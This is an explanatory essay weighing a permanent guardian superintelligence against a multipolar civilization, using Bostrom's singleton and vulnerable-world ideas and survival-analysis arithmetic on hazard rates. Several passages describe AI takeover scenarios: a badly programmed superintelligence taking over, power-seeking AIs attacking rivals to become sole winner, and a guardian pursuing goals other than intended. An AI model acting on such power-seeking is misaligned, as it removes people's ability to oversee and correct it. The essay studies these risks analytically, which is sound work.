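# Would a permanent guardian superintelligence lower total existential risk compared with a multipolar civilization?

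## What exactly is being compared?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Researchers disagree about which world order would make one least likely. One proposal is to give a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task) permanent authority to prevent such catastrophes. The alternative is a world that stays divided among several powers and copes with its dangers through deterrence, treaties and trial and error. Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out at Oxford in the early 2000s.

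### Existential catastrophe

The usual definition comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Because the loss of potential must be permanent, Bostrom counted a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as horrible but endurable, since humanity could recover from it. The same regime would qualify if it had the means to last forever. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point whatever it does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

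Bostrom's list of possible catastrophes includes failures of both kinds of world. A divided world could suffer nuclear war, an arms race in nanotechnology, a terrorist's engineered virus, or a long evolutionary competition that eliminates whatever people value. The failures of a unified world include a misguided world government that uses surveillance or mind control to halt progress permanently, a global totalitarian regime, and a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over. It follows that an AI that kept every human alive but permanently held civilization to a small fraction of its potential would also be an existential catastrophe, so counting deaths is not enough to compare the two worlds.

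### Singleton and guardian

Bostrom's name for a unified order is "singleton", after the term in set theory for a set with one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and gave that agency two powers in particular:

1. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
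2. It can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Even a government of the whole Earth would fail this test if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach. So a guardian that let people found an independent colony on Mars would stop being a singleton once the colony could threaten it. Several singletons could exist in one universe, though, if they were too far apart to affect each other.

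In other respects the concept is loose. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic. Bostrom even allowed for a singleton with no central body. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour other followers. If enough people adopt it and can monitor and enforce compliance, the remaining people do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, it is a singleton. According to the entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, humanity has to act roughly like one coherent agent.

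A singleton need not be monolithic or oppressive. It could contain many different groups pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. A superintelligent singleton might be almost impossible to notice in daily life, since it could limit itself to enforcing a few background conditions such as security. Bostrom warned readers against picturing a large, rigid and meddlesome human bureaucracy. But the term also covers very bad cases. LessWrong's community glossary entry *Singleton* adds that a singleton might obliterate the civilization it rules as soon as it came to power. According to Bostrom, all singletons are able to solve global coordination problems, but they may not use that ability well.

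A guardian is a singleton in the form of a superintelligent AI, whose makers intend it to protect humanity from existential catastrophe and to hold its authority permanently. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires neither this purpose nor permanence, though he thought a singleton might prove perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. A guardian's makers may fail to give it the purpose they intend, so the risk from an AI that was built as a guardian but pursues other goals counts toward the total risk of the guardian option.

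### Multipolar civilization

A multipolar civilization has several independent powers (states, firms or AIs), none of which can impose its will on all the others. *Superintelligence 17*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes the book's version as a situation in which no single agent takes over the world. It might arise by itself, or people might aim for it because they think it safer. It is harder to analyse, because one has to know how the agents would treat each other as well as what each wants.

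A guardian should be compared with a multipolar civilization of the same date, not with today's multipolar world. If humanity can build a superintelligent guardian, it can probably build other superintelligent AIs, and a multipolar civilization would have to live with them. Researchers have studied such a civilization less than a world with a single superintelligence. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) finds that most alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) starts from one central superintelligence whose errors could be catastrophic.

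The definitions are also asymmetric, because a multipolar civilization can later become a singleton, but a guardian that works as intended would prevent a change back to a multipolar one.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton, and against

The case for a singleton is that some problems may have no solution while many independent agencies share power at the top level. Bostrom lists four such problems. Arms races are expensive even when they end peacefully, and with powerful enough weapons they could end in extinction. A race to colonize space could use up resources that everyone might have shared. A single state, group or person with a decisive technological lead could harm the rest of humanity or take most of the available resources. Evolution among competing agents may lead to a dreadful outcome, which a singleton could prevent by deliberately changing which traits succeed. As Bostrom saw,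 the inequality created by a technological lead is also a risk of singletons, because whoever gains such a lead may become one. He answered that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

The case against a singleton starts with the possibility that it is a bad one. States can turn bad too, but when a singleton does, the whole civilization goes with it. Competition, emigration and the example of other countries limit the damage one failing state can do. A singleton would lack these outside pressures, although a good one might compensate by keeping a variety of societies inside itself. Some singletons would also waste a lot on extra layers of bureaucracy. Creating one may be dangerous, especially if one nation tries to do it by force against powerful opponents. Bostrom added that trying to prevent a singleton can be costly and risky as well.

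Bostrom did not add these up. He attributed the advantages to a singleton "of a good type" but did not estimate how likely a singleton is to be of that type. Most of the dispute over a guardian is about that probability.

### Whether one will form, and whether it should

Bostrom also predicted that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called this the singleton hypothesis and thought it more likely true than not. His main evidence was the long trend toward larger-scale social organization, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance, communications and AI might extend the trend. A disaster might also extend it, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Cryptography might work against it by making central control harder.

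Predictions of this kind have a poor record over short periods. Around 1950, Bertrand Russell expected world government, global war or population collapse by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseen happened. In *pause at least after unipolarity*, Matolcsi (2026) expects one party or coalition to gain a lasting worldwide monopoly on military force within a lifetime. When readers pointed to Russell's failed prediction, Matolcsi replied that Russell had overestimated the pace of military technology, and that AI will now speed it up again. That may be right, but the forecast then depends mostly on how AI changes warfare rather than on the historical trend.

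Whether a singleton will form is a separate matter from whether it would be good. Matolcsi calls the unipolar world he expects an alarming prospect. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein keep the two questions apart in a draft paper on how many superintelligences will shape the future. To estimate the likelihood, they imagine two power-seeking AIs, one of which starts first and attacks the other as soon as it can. The leader ends up alone if

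AT < LT + DT

where AT is the time it needs to plan and carry out an attack, LT is how far the second AI lags behind, and DT is the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence. If the lag is a matter of months while attacks and defences take days, a lone winner is very likely. With probabilities that the two philosophers chose for illustration, the chance is at least 92 per cent. Yet they tentatively judge that a world with many superintelligences would be the safer one. They tell readers who disagree to keep the model and simply reverse every recommendation.

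Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their preference for many superintelligences over one on a thought experiment. Suppose one in ten superintelligences has values aligned with humanity's. Humanity then has a one-in-ten chance with a single superintelligence, but with a large population it can count on about a tenth of them as allies, and perhaps on a place in a coalition. The argument works only if the AIs' values are more or less independent of one another, and AIs built by similar methods might well be misaligned in the same way. A tenth of the population may also be too few to protect anyone. The single AI in the example is whichever one happened to win, whereas people would design a guardian for its job, perhaps with better odds of alignment. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if many AIs would fight persistently, humanity might do better to gamble on a single one.

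### Arrangements in between

Real proposals rarely fall at either end of the scale, and Bostrom's two powers help to place them. For example, in the discussion of Matolcsi's essay, one reader suggested that the United States of 2000, with no serious rival, already had something like the unipolarity he describes. Matolcsi disagreed because China had nuclear weapons, Russia might have reacted to an attack on China, and American dominance has since faded. A dominant state in that position cannot block every threat to its supremacy, so the world is still multipolar.

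Treaties are harder to classify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the race towards superintelligence as a collective action problem, in which the racers are stuck even if they fear the result. A treaty might let them stop, but the world remains multipolar as long as a major signatory can withdraw and start building again. To prevent this, Matolcsi proposes that the major powers give AIs enough military force that no human army could overcome them. The AIs would stop anyone from building superintelligence or other terrible weapons, and stop the major powers from invading each other, while states kept their sovereignty in other matters. Such a force would have Bostrom's first power but only part of the second, since it would tax nobody. Matolcsi also suggests that the major powers might be able to dissolve it if they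 all agreed. With that provision, it would fall short of a guardian because its authority would not be permanent.

A civilization with many AIs in balance would be multipolar, whether a few AIs hold each other in check or a vast population of them trades and competes. But if they all came to share the same basic goals, or bound themselves to a common code that none could break, they would together form a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even without any conquest.

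The labels "unipolar" and "multipolar" can mislead here. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, guesses that an attempt at a unipolar outcome has a one-in-four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and an attempt at a multipolar outcome has a three-in-four chance. In the essay, "unipolar" means that one nation wins, while "multipolar" includes a single superintelligence that the nuclear powers build together and whose decisions shape the rest of history. Bostrom would call that superintelligence a singleton. Much of the gap between the two guesses therefore reflects the difference between building in a secret rush and building under joint inspection, so it gives little help in choosing between one authority and many.

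### The four parts of the comparison

Even with the terms fixed, "which world is safer?" contains four questions.

The comparison includes the risk of getting to each world. Bostrom distinguished the risk of moving to a new state of affairs (step risk) from the risk of remaining in one (state risk), and EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains the difference. A step risk arises once, during the transition, and generally does not grow with the time the transition takes. For a guardian, this is the establishment risk, the chance that the attempt to create one causes an existential catastrophe. If members of a multipolar civilization also build superintelligent AIs, they run the risk that one escapes control, so only the difference between the two risks counts.

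State risk is the risk that comes with each further year, and it accumulates. An asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can. The argument for a guardian is that it is worth accepting a large step risk, the one-time risk of the transition, in return for a smaller state risk. Whether that is true depends on the hazard rates and how long they last.

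The comparison depends on how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen. A multipolar civilization can suffer a terrible war and recover, but it can also fail completely, for instance through an engineered plague. Bostrom judged that even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would fall short of an existential catastrophe. A guardian might fail far less often, but a larger share of its failures could be final because nobody outside could correct it. Final failures also differ in severity, since some people would think an endless tyranny worse than extinction.

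Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Someone who follows it strictly will ignore how good survival would be, because all okay outcomes count the same. Others will care whether people under a guardian could still govern themselves, or whether competition in a world without one would leave anything worth having. It is easy to count such losses twice. A permanent and drastic loss is already an existential catastrophe and belongs with the risks, while a milder one lowers the value of surviving. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as drastic, so two people could agree on every fact about a safe but stunted world and still disagree about whether it counts as one.

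## How do hazard rates decide which world is safer?

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that actuaries use to study lifespans, lets us compare the risk of establishing a guardian with the risk it removes afterwards.

### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over time, and the chance of surviving is e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, uses this relation to explain why things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer. At a constant 1% per century, H reaches 0.1 after a thousand years and 1 after ten thousand, so the chance of survival is about 90% and 37% respectively. Under a constant rate, a civilization that has survived for ten thousand years faces the same danger in its next century as it did in its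 first.

*Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an essay that began as an internal paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats a one-off risk as cutting the chance of survival by a fixed proportion at a single moment. On a logarithmic plot of survival over time, a constant hazard rate gives a straight line sloping down, and a one-off risk lowers the line without changing its slope. The line for a guardian that works starts lower than the line for a multipolar civilization but falls more slowly, so the two eventually cross. The essay reports that natural species die out at roughly constant rates, which makes a constant rate a reasonable first guess, but its author thought nobody knew enough to draw up a sensible mortality table for humanity.

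### The break-even time

Let e be the establishment risk, g the guardian's hazard rate and m the hazard rate of a multipolar civilization, and suppose that g and m never change. The chances of surviving to time T are:

guardian: (1 − e) × exp(−gT)

multipolar civilization: exp(−mT)

At first the guardian is behind. If m is greater than g, it draws level at

T = −ln(1 − e) / (m − g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The numerator is the establishment risk expressed as a cumulative hazard, and the denominator is the hazard that the guardian saves in each century.

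This example assumes an establishment risk of 10%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, and a guardian with a hazard rate of 0.01% per century. Nobody has measured either number, and they only illustrate how the formula behaves. If m is 1% per century, the guardian breaks even after about 11 centuries. If m is 0.1%, it takes about 117 centuries, roughly the time since farming began. The table gives the chance of survival in each case, and in a third case where m starts at 1% and halves every century.

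| Time from now | Guardian | m = 1% | m = 0.1% | m halves every century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 90.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 10 centuries | 89.9% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| 100 centuries | 89.1% | 36.8% | 90.5% | 98.6% |
| 1,000 centuries | 81.4% | 0.005% | 36.8% | 98.6% |

The break-even time is sensitive to e and m but hardly to g, as long as g is far below m. Doubling the establishment risk to 20% delays break-even from 11 centuries to 23. A guardian with no hazard after its creation would break even only about a decade sooner than one with a rate of 0.01%.

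So far, the calculation has included a one-off risk, e, only for the guardian. If a multipolar civilization also runs a one-off risk, u, from its own superintelligent AIs, the numerator becomes ln(1 − u) − ln(1 − e). With u at 5%, break-even comes after five and a half centuries instead of 11. If u is as large as e, the guardian's cumulative risk is never higher than the multipolar civilization's.

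Published guesses at the present danger are far above 1% per century. Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. That figure is unsuitable for m because it includes a 10% risk from unaligned AI, much of which belongs to the transition. Ismam, a writer on the EA Forum with an actuarial background, converted Ord's estimates into hazard rates by assuming a time path for each danger. These rates gave a total risk of 17.8% for the century and an expected time until catastrophe of 194 years. The 194-year figure assumes that the AI hazard stays at its peak forever after year 100. If the AI hazard ended with the century instead, Ismam's other rates would give an expected time of about 1,000 years.

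Ismam's rates, excluding AI, add up to about 8.7% for the first century. If that rate persisted, a guardian with a 10% establishment risk would break even in a little over a century. So someone who accepts Ord's numbers and expects no improvement has a strong case for a guardian, though the second assumption is its weak point.

### When the hazard rate falls

Suppose m starts at 1% and falls smoothly, halving every century. The area under the curve then never exceeds 1% divided by ln 2, or about 1.4%. The guardian started with a handicap of 10.5%, which even a perfect guardian could never make up. Under this assumption, no guardian could offset an establishment risk above about 1.4%.

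In general, a guardian is ahead at a given date only if the multipolar civilization's cumulative hazard exceeds its own by more than −ln(1 − e). We can therefore learn very little from today's hazard rate unless we also know how long it will last. If the multipolar rate again starts at 1%, it would have to take nearly eight centuries to halve for the guardian to catch up at all. Even then the guardian's lead would be temporary, because its own hazard would keep accumulating at 0.01% while the multipolar rate continued to fall towards zero.

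Ord notes in a footnote that if the cumulative hazard stays below some limit, there is a positive chance of lasting forever. A civilization whose hazard rate halves every century has such a chance, about 98.6% in this example, but one with a constant hazard rate has none, however low the rate. That includes a guardian whose rate stays at 0.01%, so a guardian would also have to keep getting safer to have any chance of lasting forever. Better defences or settlements on other planets might make m fall, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether it would fall fast enough.

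### Why an uncertain rate differs from its average

Nobody knows m, and averaging its possible values gives badly wrong survival odds over long periods. Suppose m is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% per century. The chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is almost zero at the higher rate and about 90% at the lower one, so the overall chance is about 45%. Calculating it from the average rate, 0.505%, would give only 0.6%.

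The two calculations differ because civilizations with high hazard rates tend to die out early. One that survives 1,000 centuries very probably had the low rate all along, so the expected hazard falls over time even though the true rate never changes. Ord shows this for a rate equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum K. The chance of surviving T centuries then approaches 1/(KT), which shrinks far more slowly than any exponential. If K is 1% per century, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is 10%, compared with 0.7% if the rate is fixed at the average of 0.5%. Ord stresses that the improvement is in the observer's knowledge, and the civilization itself may be no safer than before.

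In the example with two possible rates, the break-even time is 23 centuries, close to the 21 at the average rate, but the largest establishment risk worth accepting is much lower. If m were certainly 0.505%, a guardian could eventually make up for almost any establishment risk short of 100%. With even odds on 1% and 0.01%, it can never make up for a risk above 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the multipolar civilization would have been just as safe.

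The guardian's own rate, g, is uncertain too. If g had the same two possible values with the same odds, the guardian would never make up for the risk of establishing it. Over very long periods, nearly all surviving futures are those in which the rate turned out to be extremely low, so the comparison depends on which world has the better chance of such a rate. With Ord's spread of rates between zero and 1%, and a guardian fixed at exactly 0.01%, the multipolar civilization regains the higher chance of survival after about six million years, because its rate might be lower than 0.01%. By then each world's chance of survival is about 0.16%, and the reversal is mostly a result of assuming too much certainty about g.

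Surviving a century without a catastrophe is weak evidence that we live in the safer world. The probability of doing so is 99.0% in the dangerous world and 99.99% in the safe one, so it moves even odds only to about 1.01 to 1 in favour of the safe world. Doubling the odds would take about 7,000 years of survival. The LessWrong essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* draws a related distinction, treating the chance that a bridge will fail, for which engineers can count past failures, as a different type of probability from the chance that AI will kill everyone.

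### What survival is worth

Comparing the two worlds at a single date leaves out everything that happens before and after it. An alternative is to count the centuries of civilization one can expect. David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, does this by extending a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence is worth v, each carries the same probability r of a catastrophe, and nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The value of the future is then

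V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

In Thorstad's models, cutting the risk in this century alone by a fraction f is worth only fv, where v is the value of one century, whatever the risk per century r is. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because it returns to its old level in the next century. Cutting the risk by the same fraction in every century is worth more, f/(1 − f) × v/r, but if the risk is 20%, even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45 centuries. Thorstad argues that in these models a high risk weakens the case for spending heavily to reduce it, although people who think the risk is high usually draw the opposite conclusion.

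A guardian is unusual because its makers want to reduce the risk to a very low level and keep it there. With the rates used earlier, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.01% per century raises the value of the future from 99 centuries to 9,999. Subtracting a tenth for the establishment risk leaves about 9,000. On these numbers, the guardian would be worth building even if the attempt had a 99% chance of destroying humanity. Few people would accept that gamble, and the conclusion depends on the assumption that a multipolar civilization will never get its risk below 1%.

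Thorstad thinks that the best way to defend a high value for reducing risk now is the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high for N centuries and then drops to a low level rₗ. The value of the future becomes a weighted average:

V = [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)ᴺ × v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ

The weight on the safe world, (1 − r)ᴺ, is the chance of surviving the dangerous period. The next table gives Thorstad's results for an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The values are in centuries of life at the present level.

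| Risk per century after the perils | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The value is large only when the period of peril is short and the later risk is very low. (Thorstad's text gives the figure of 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives it for 0.01%.) *High risk, low reward*, a revised version of the paper, adds a comparison. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long life ahead if they survive, should do a lot to get through it. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might as well enjoy the time left.

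Thorstad then argues that the usual reasons for expecting the perils to end, such as growing wisdom or wealth, are too weak to support such a large fall in risk. *High risk, low reward* sets aside, in a footnote, the argument most relevant to a guardian, which is that AI might end the perils by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad considers the questions this raises too difficult for the space of a paper. His scepticism about the time of perils therefore does not weaken the case for a guardian. If anything it strengthens that case, since a world whose risks will not fall enough through growing wisdom or wealth has more need of something to suppress them.

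### Rendall's reply

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, Rendall objects to assuming a constant rate. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. Rendall finds this depressingly plausible for one century, but it implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years, which seems much too high. The long-run risk may be lower because some dangers, such as the creation of superintelligence, arise once and may not persist, and some suspected dangers may not exist at all. If superintelligence is impossible, humanity does not face a new risk from it each year, and surviving the first century is good evidence about later ones. The true rate might also be a tenth of Stern's or less, as the economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested.

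Rendall also considers the possibility, which Thorstad left aside, that a benign singleton might neutralize the other existential risks. It might do so permanently, as Thorstad rightly requires. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall answered that the figure was a subjective judgement.

This is a fairly convincing answer to Thorstad, because even a 5% chance of lasting safety makes the expected future very long. It is a much weaker argument for a guardian, because the 5 or 10% also covers space settlement and unforeseen developments, which a multipolar civilization could have as well. Most of Rendall's other points also weaken the case for a guardian, because they lower m. If the danger from AI ends with the transition, or if some feared dangers turn out to be imaginary, a guardian has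 less to protect people from and takes longer to offset the risk of creating it.

### Other shapes of risk

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán of the research organization Rethink Priorities, compares other risk profiles, namely a constant risk, a time of perils, a series of "great filters" (dangerous periods separated by calmer ones) and a risk that decays exponentially towards a floor. It uses each profile to value an action that cuts extinction risk by one part in ten thousand for five years. If every year has the same value, the action is worth about 18 times as much in a time of perils as under a constant risk. Adding a second great filter reduces that value by a little under a fifth. The assumed growth in the value of each year affects the results far more than either of these changes in risk profile, and the results span about eight orders of magnitude across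 all the cases.

Muñoz Morán also proves that the expected value of the future is finite in these models unless the risk tends to zero. A commenter on the EA Forum, in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, attributed this to the minimum risk. The model's low-risk periods have an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 10⁴³ of surviving another million years. That minimum is about 1% per century, the same as m in the first example above and a hundred times the guardian's g. Using one model's "low risk" in another can therefore easily change the answer by a factor of a hundred.

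Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions reduce risk for longer than 50 years, since politics and technology change and somebody else might have done the same thing a little later. A guardian would have to be a very large exception to this. A companion report by David Bernard for Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises behind the view that aligned AI will end the time of perils and open up an enormously valuable future. Five of them concern the hazard rate under a guardian:

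- The AI is able to solve the other existential risks.
- It also stops any misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actor ever controls it.
- No unknown danger defeats it.

Bernard shows that if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, a 75% credence in each would give only a 0.56% credence in the whole. He warns that this multiplication can mislead because the premises are correlated. For example, an AI that can prevent a plague can probably also stop a rival AI. Some of the 18 are irrelevant to the choice between the two worlds, such as the premise that animals' lives will not be too bad.

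The same exercise with only the five premises gives 24%. Suppose a guardian has a 24% chance of achieving its rate of 0.01% per century and is otherwise no safer than a multipolar civilization, whose rate stays at 1% forever. With an establishment risk of 10%, the break-even point moves from 11 centuries to 39. The guardian still offers better odds of survival in the long run, because a constant 1% risk eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain for the multipolar civilization. But these assumptions favor the guardian, since a flawed one might well be more dangerous than having none.

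### How much the shape of the curve matters

A 2026 analysis by Sepulveda-Jimenez measures how much the choice of hazard curve affects forecasts. It uses three kinds of model to estimate the chance that civilization will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, a question Sepulveda-Jimenez describes as deliberately ill-posed. The first is a time-of-perils model. In the second, civilization moves through a sequence of states while any of several competing risks could end it. In the third, the hazard rate depends on how AI capabilities and governance develop together.

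Sepulveda-Jimenez gives the rates in all three models a joint prior distribution, in which high values tend to occur together, and updates it on forecasts of extinction by 2100. The median estimate of collapse ranges from about 0.01 to 0.49. The choice of model accounts for almost all of this range, which is wider than the uncertainty within any one model. The evidence tightly constrains only the natural background rate, which humanity's long survival shows to be low. The forecasts hardly change the prior once the analysis allows for the difference between extinction, which forecasters were asked about, and collapse, which the models describe.

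A 1% chance of collapse over ten centuries averages out to a hazard rate of 0.1% per century, and a 49% chance to 6.7%. If those rates persisted, a guardian with e at 10% and g at 0.01% would break even after about 116 centuries at the lower rate and about a century and a half at the higher one. The 1% figure comes from a case labelled "post-alignment", so it may reflect a better starting position as well as a different curve.

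Better forecasts may not narrow the range soon. The updating used results from a tournament in which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much.

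Models of collapse don't always measure existential risk. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates ten futures over 1,000 years, in which civilizations can collapse and recover. The assumed hazard rate had the most influence in only one of the seven scenarios prone to collapse, where the main cause was outside shocks rather than exhausted resources. A collapse followed by recovery does not count towards m, so estimating m from the frequency of collapses overstates the danger of a multipolar civilization.

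### Which assumptions favour which world

The case for a guardian is strongest if a multipolar civilization's hazard rate would stay well above the guardian's for many centuries. A single dangerous century is enough only if the hazard the guardian would remove in that century exceeds the risk of establishing it. The guardian's advocates also need reason to believe that its own hazard rate will stay low over the same period. Their case is stronger if a multipolar civilization would run nearly the same one-off risk with its own AIs. A multipolar civilization compares best with a guardian if its danger is concentrated in the transition to advanced AI, which a guardian's makers must also survive, or if its hazard rate will fall quickly afterwards. Any substantial chance that its rate is already very low also counts in its favor.

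Much depends, too, on how one values the distant future. Suppose someone discounts it by a rate d per century, and every century of survival has the same value otherwise. With constant hazard rates, a guardian is worth building only if

e < (m − g) / (m + d)

With m at 1%, g at 0.01% and no discounting, this gives the 99% limit on establishment risk found earlier. A discount rate of 0.1% per year, or 10% per century, lowers the limit to 9%, so the guardian with an establishment risk of 10% is no longer worth it. At 1% per year the limit is about 1%. Many economists accept discount rates of this size, but some philosophers reject any discounting of future lives, so two people could agree on every hazard rate and still choose different worlds.

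Civilization does not have to make this choice now. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* concludes that a risky transition which lowers later hazards should come early, unless hurrying makes it riskier. With m constant at 1%, postponing the guardian by a century adds 0.99% in hazard. The delay is worthwhile if a century of research lowers the establishment risk from 10% to about 9.1% or less, which is a modest improvement for that much time. If m falls during the delay, waiting adds less hazard.

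## How dangerous is a world that no one can police?

The case for a guardian needs a reason to think that a multipolar civilization's hazard rate, m, would stay high. The best-known reason is Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that somebody may eventually invent a technology that a civilization organized like ours is very unlikely to withstand.

### The urn of inventions

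Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it cannot put a ball back.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But suppose Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would try to guess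 the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently. Confiscating glass and batteries would leave fragments and hidden stocks everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can assemble a bomb.

The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

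1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have widely varied motives. Many of them want money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

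Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. That number is a guess, but such people probably exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

A multipolar civilization has limited capacity for global governance more or less by definition, but it could still have effective preventive policing if each state policed its own residents closely enough. Every state would have to do so, however. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

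### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people who mean well use it by mistake | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the Earth into strange matter |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them | "Safe first strike": whoever launches nuclear weapons first survives almost unharmed, so fear alone could start a war |
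| 2b | A great many people gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |

Whether a weapon creates a type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilization would be gone within a few years.

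Types 2a and 2b need no apocalyptic residual, because people with ordinary motives would do the damage. For type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it, and guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people. In type 2a, the states themselves are the danger, so better policing inside each state doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax and conscript effectively. A multipolar civilization is at its greatest disadvantage with both types.

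Type 0 is different because everyone would mistakenly agree to go ahead, so better coordination would not help. A guardian could reduce this risk only by being better at spotting the mistake. Rival superintelligent AIs might spot it too, but they might be less willing to wait while somebody checked. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They might well have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. He counts that case as type 2a, since rivalry would have caused it, and gives the race to build superintelligence as a real example. The developer in the lead may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing to someone more reckless. An attempt to build a guardian could create this same vulnerability.

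Bostrom considers two ways of removing vulnerabilities without stronger policing or global governance. Stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, though it makes sense to avoid or delay particular dangerous inventions. Changing people's motives would help when the danger comes from a handful of states, but hardly at all with type 1 vulnerabilities, where one remaining fanatic may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

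### What the hypothesis leaves open

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. Devastation on the scale Bostrom describes would still fall well short of an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true and m still close to zero. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but deliberately uses a lower threshold, because even people who distrust surveillance might accept it to prevent destruction on a smaller scale. The hypothesis also gives no date for the arrival of the dangerous capabilities, and we can't calculate a hazard rate without one.

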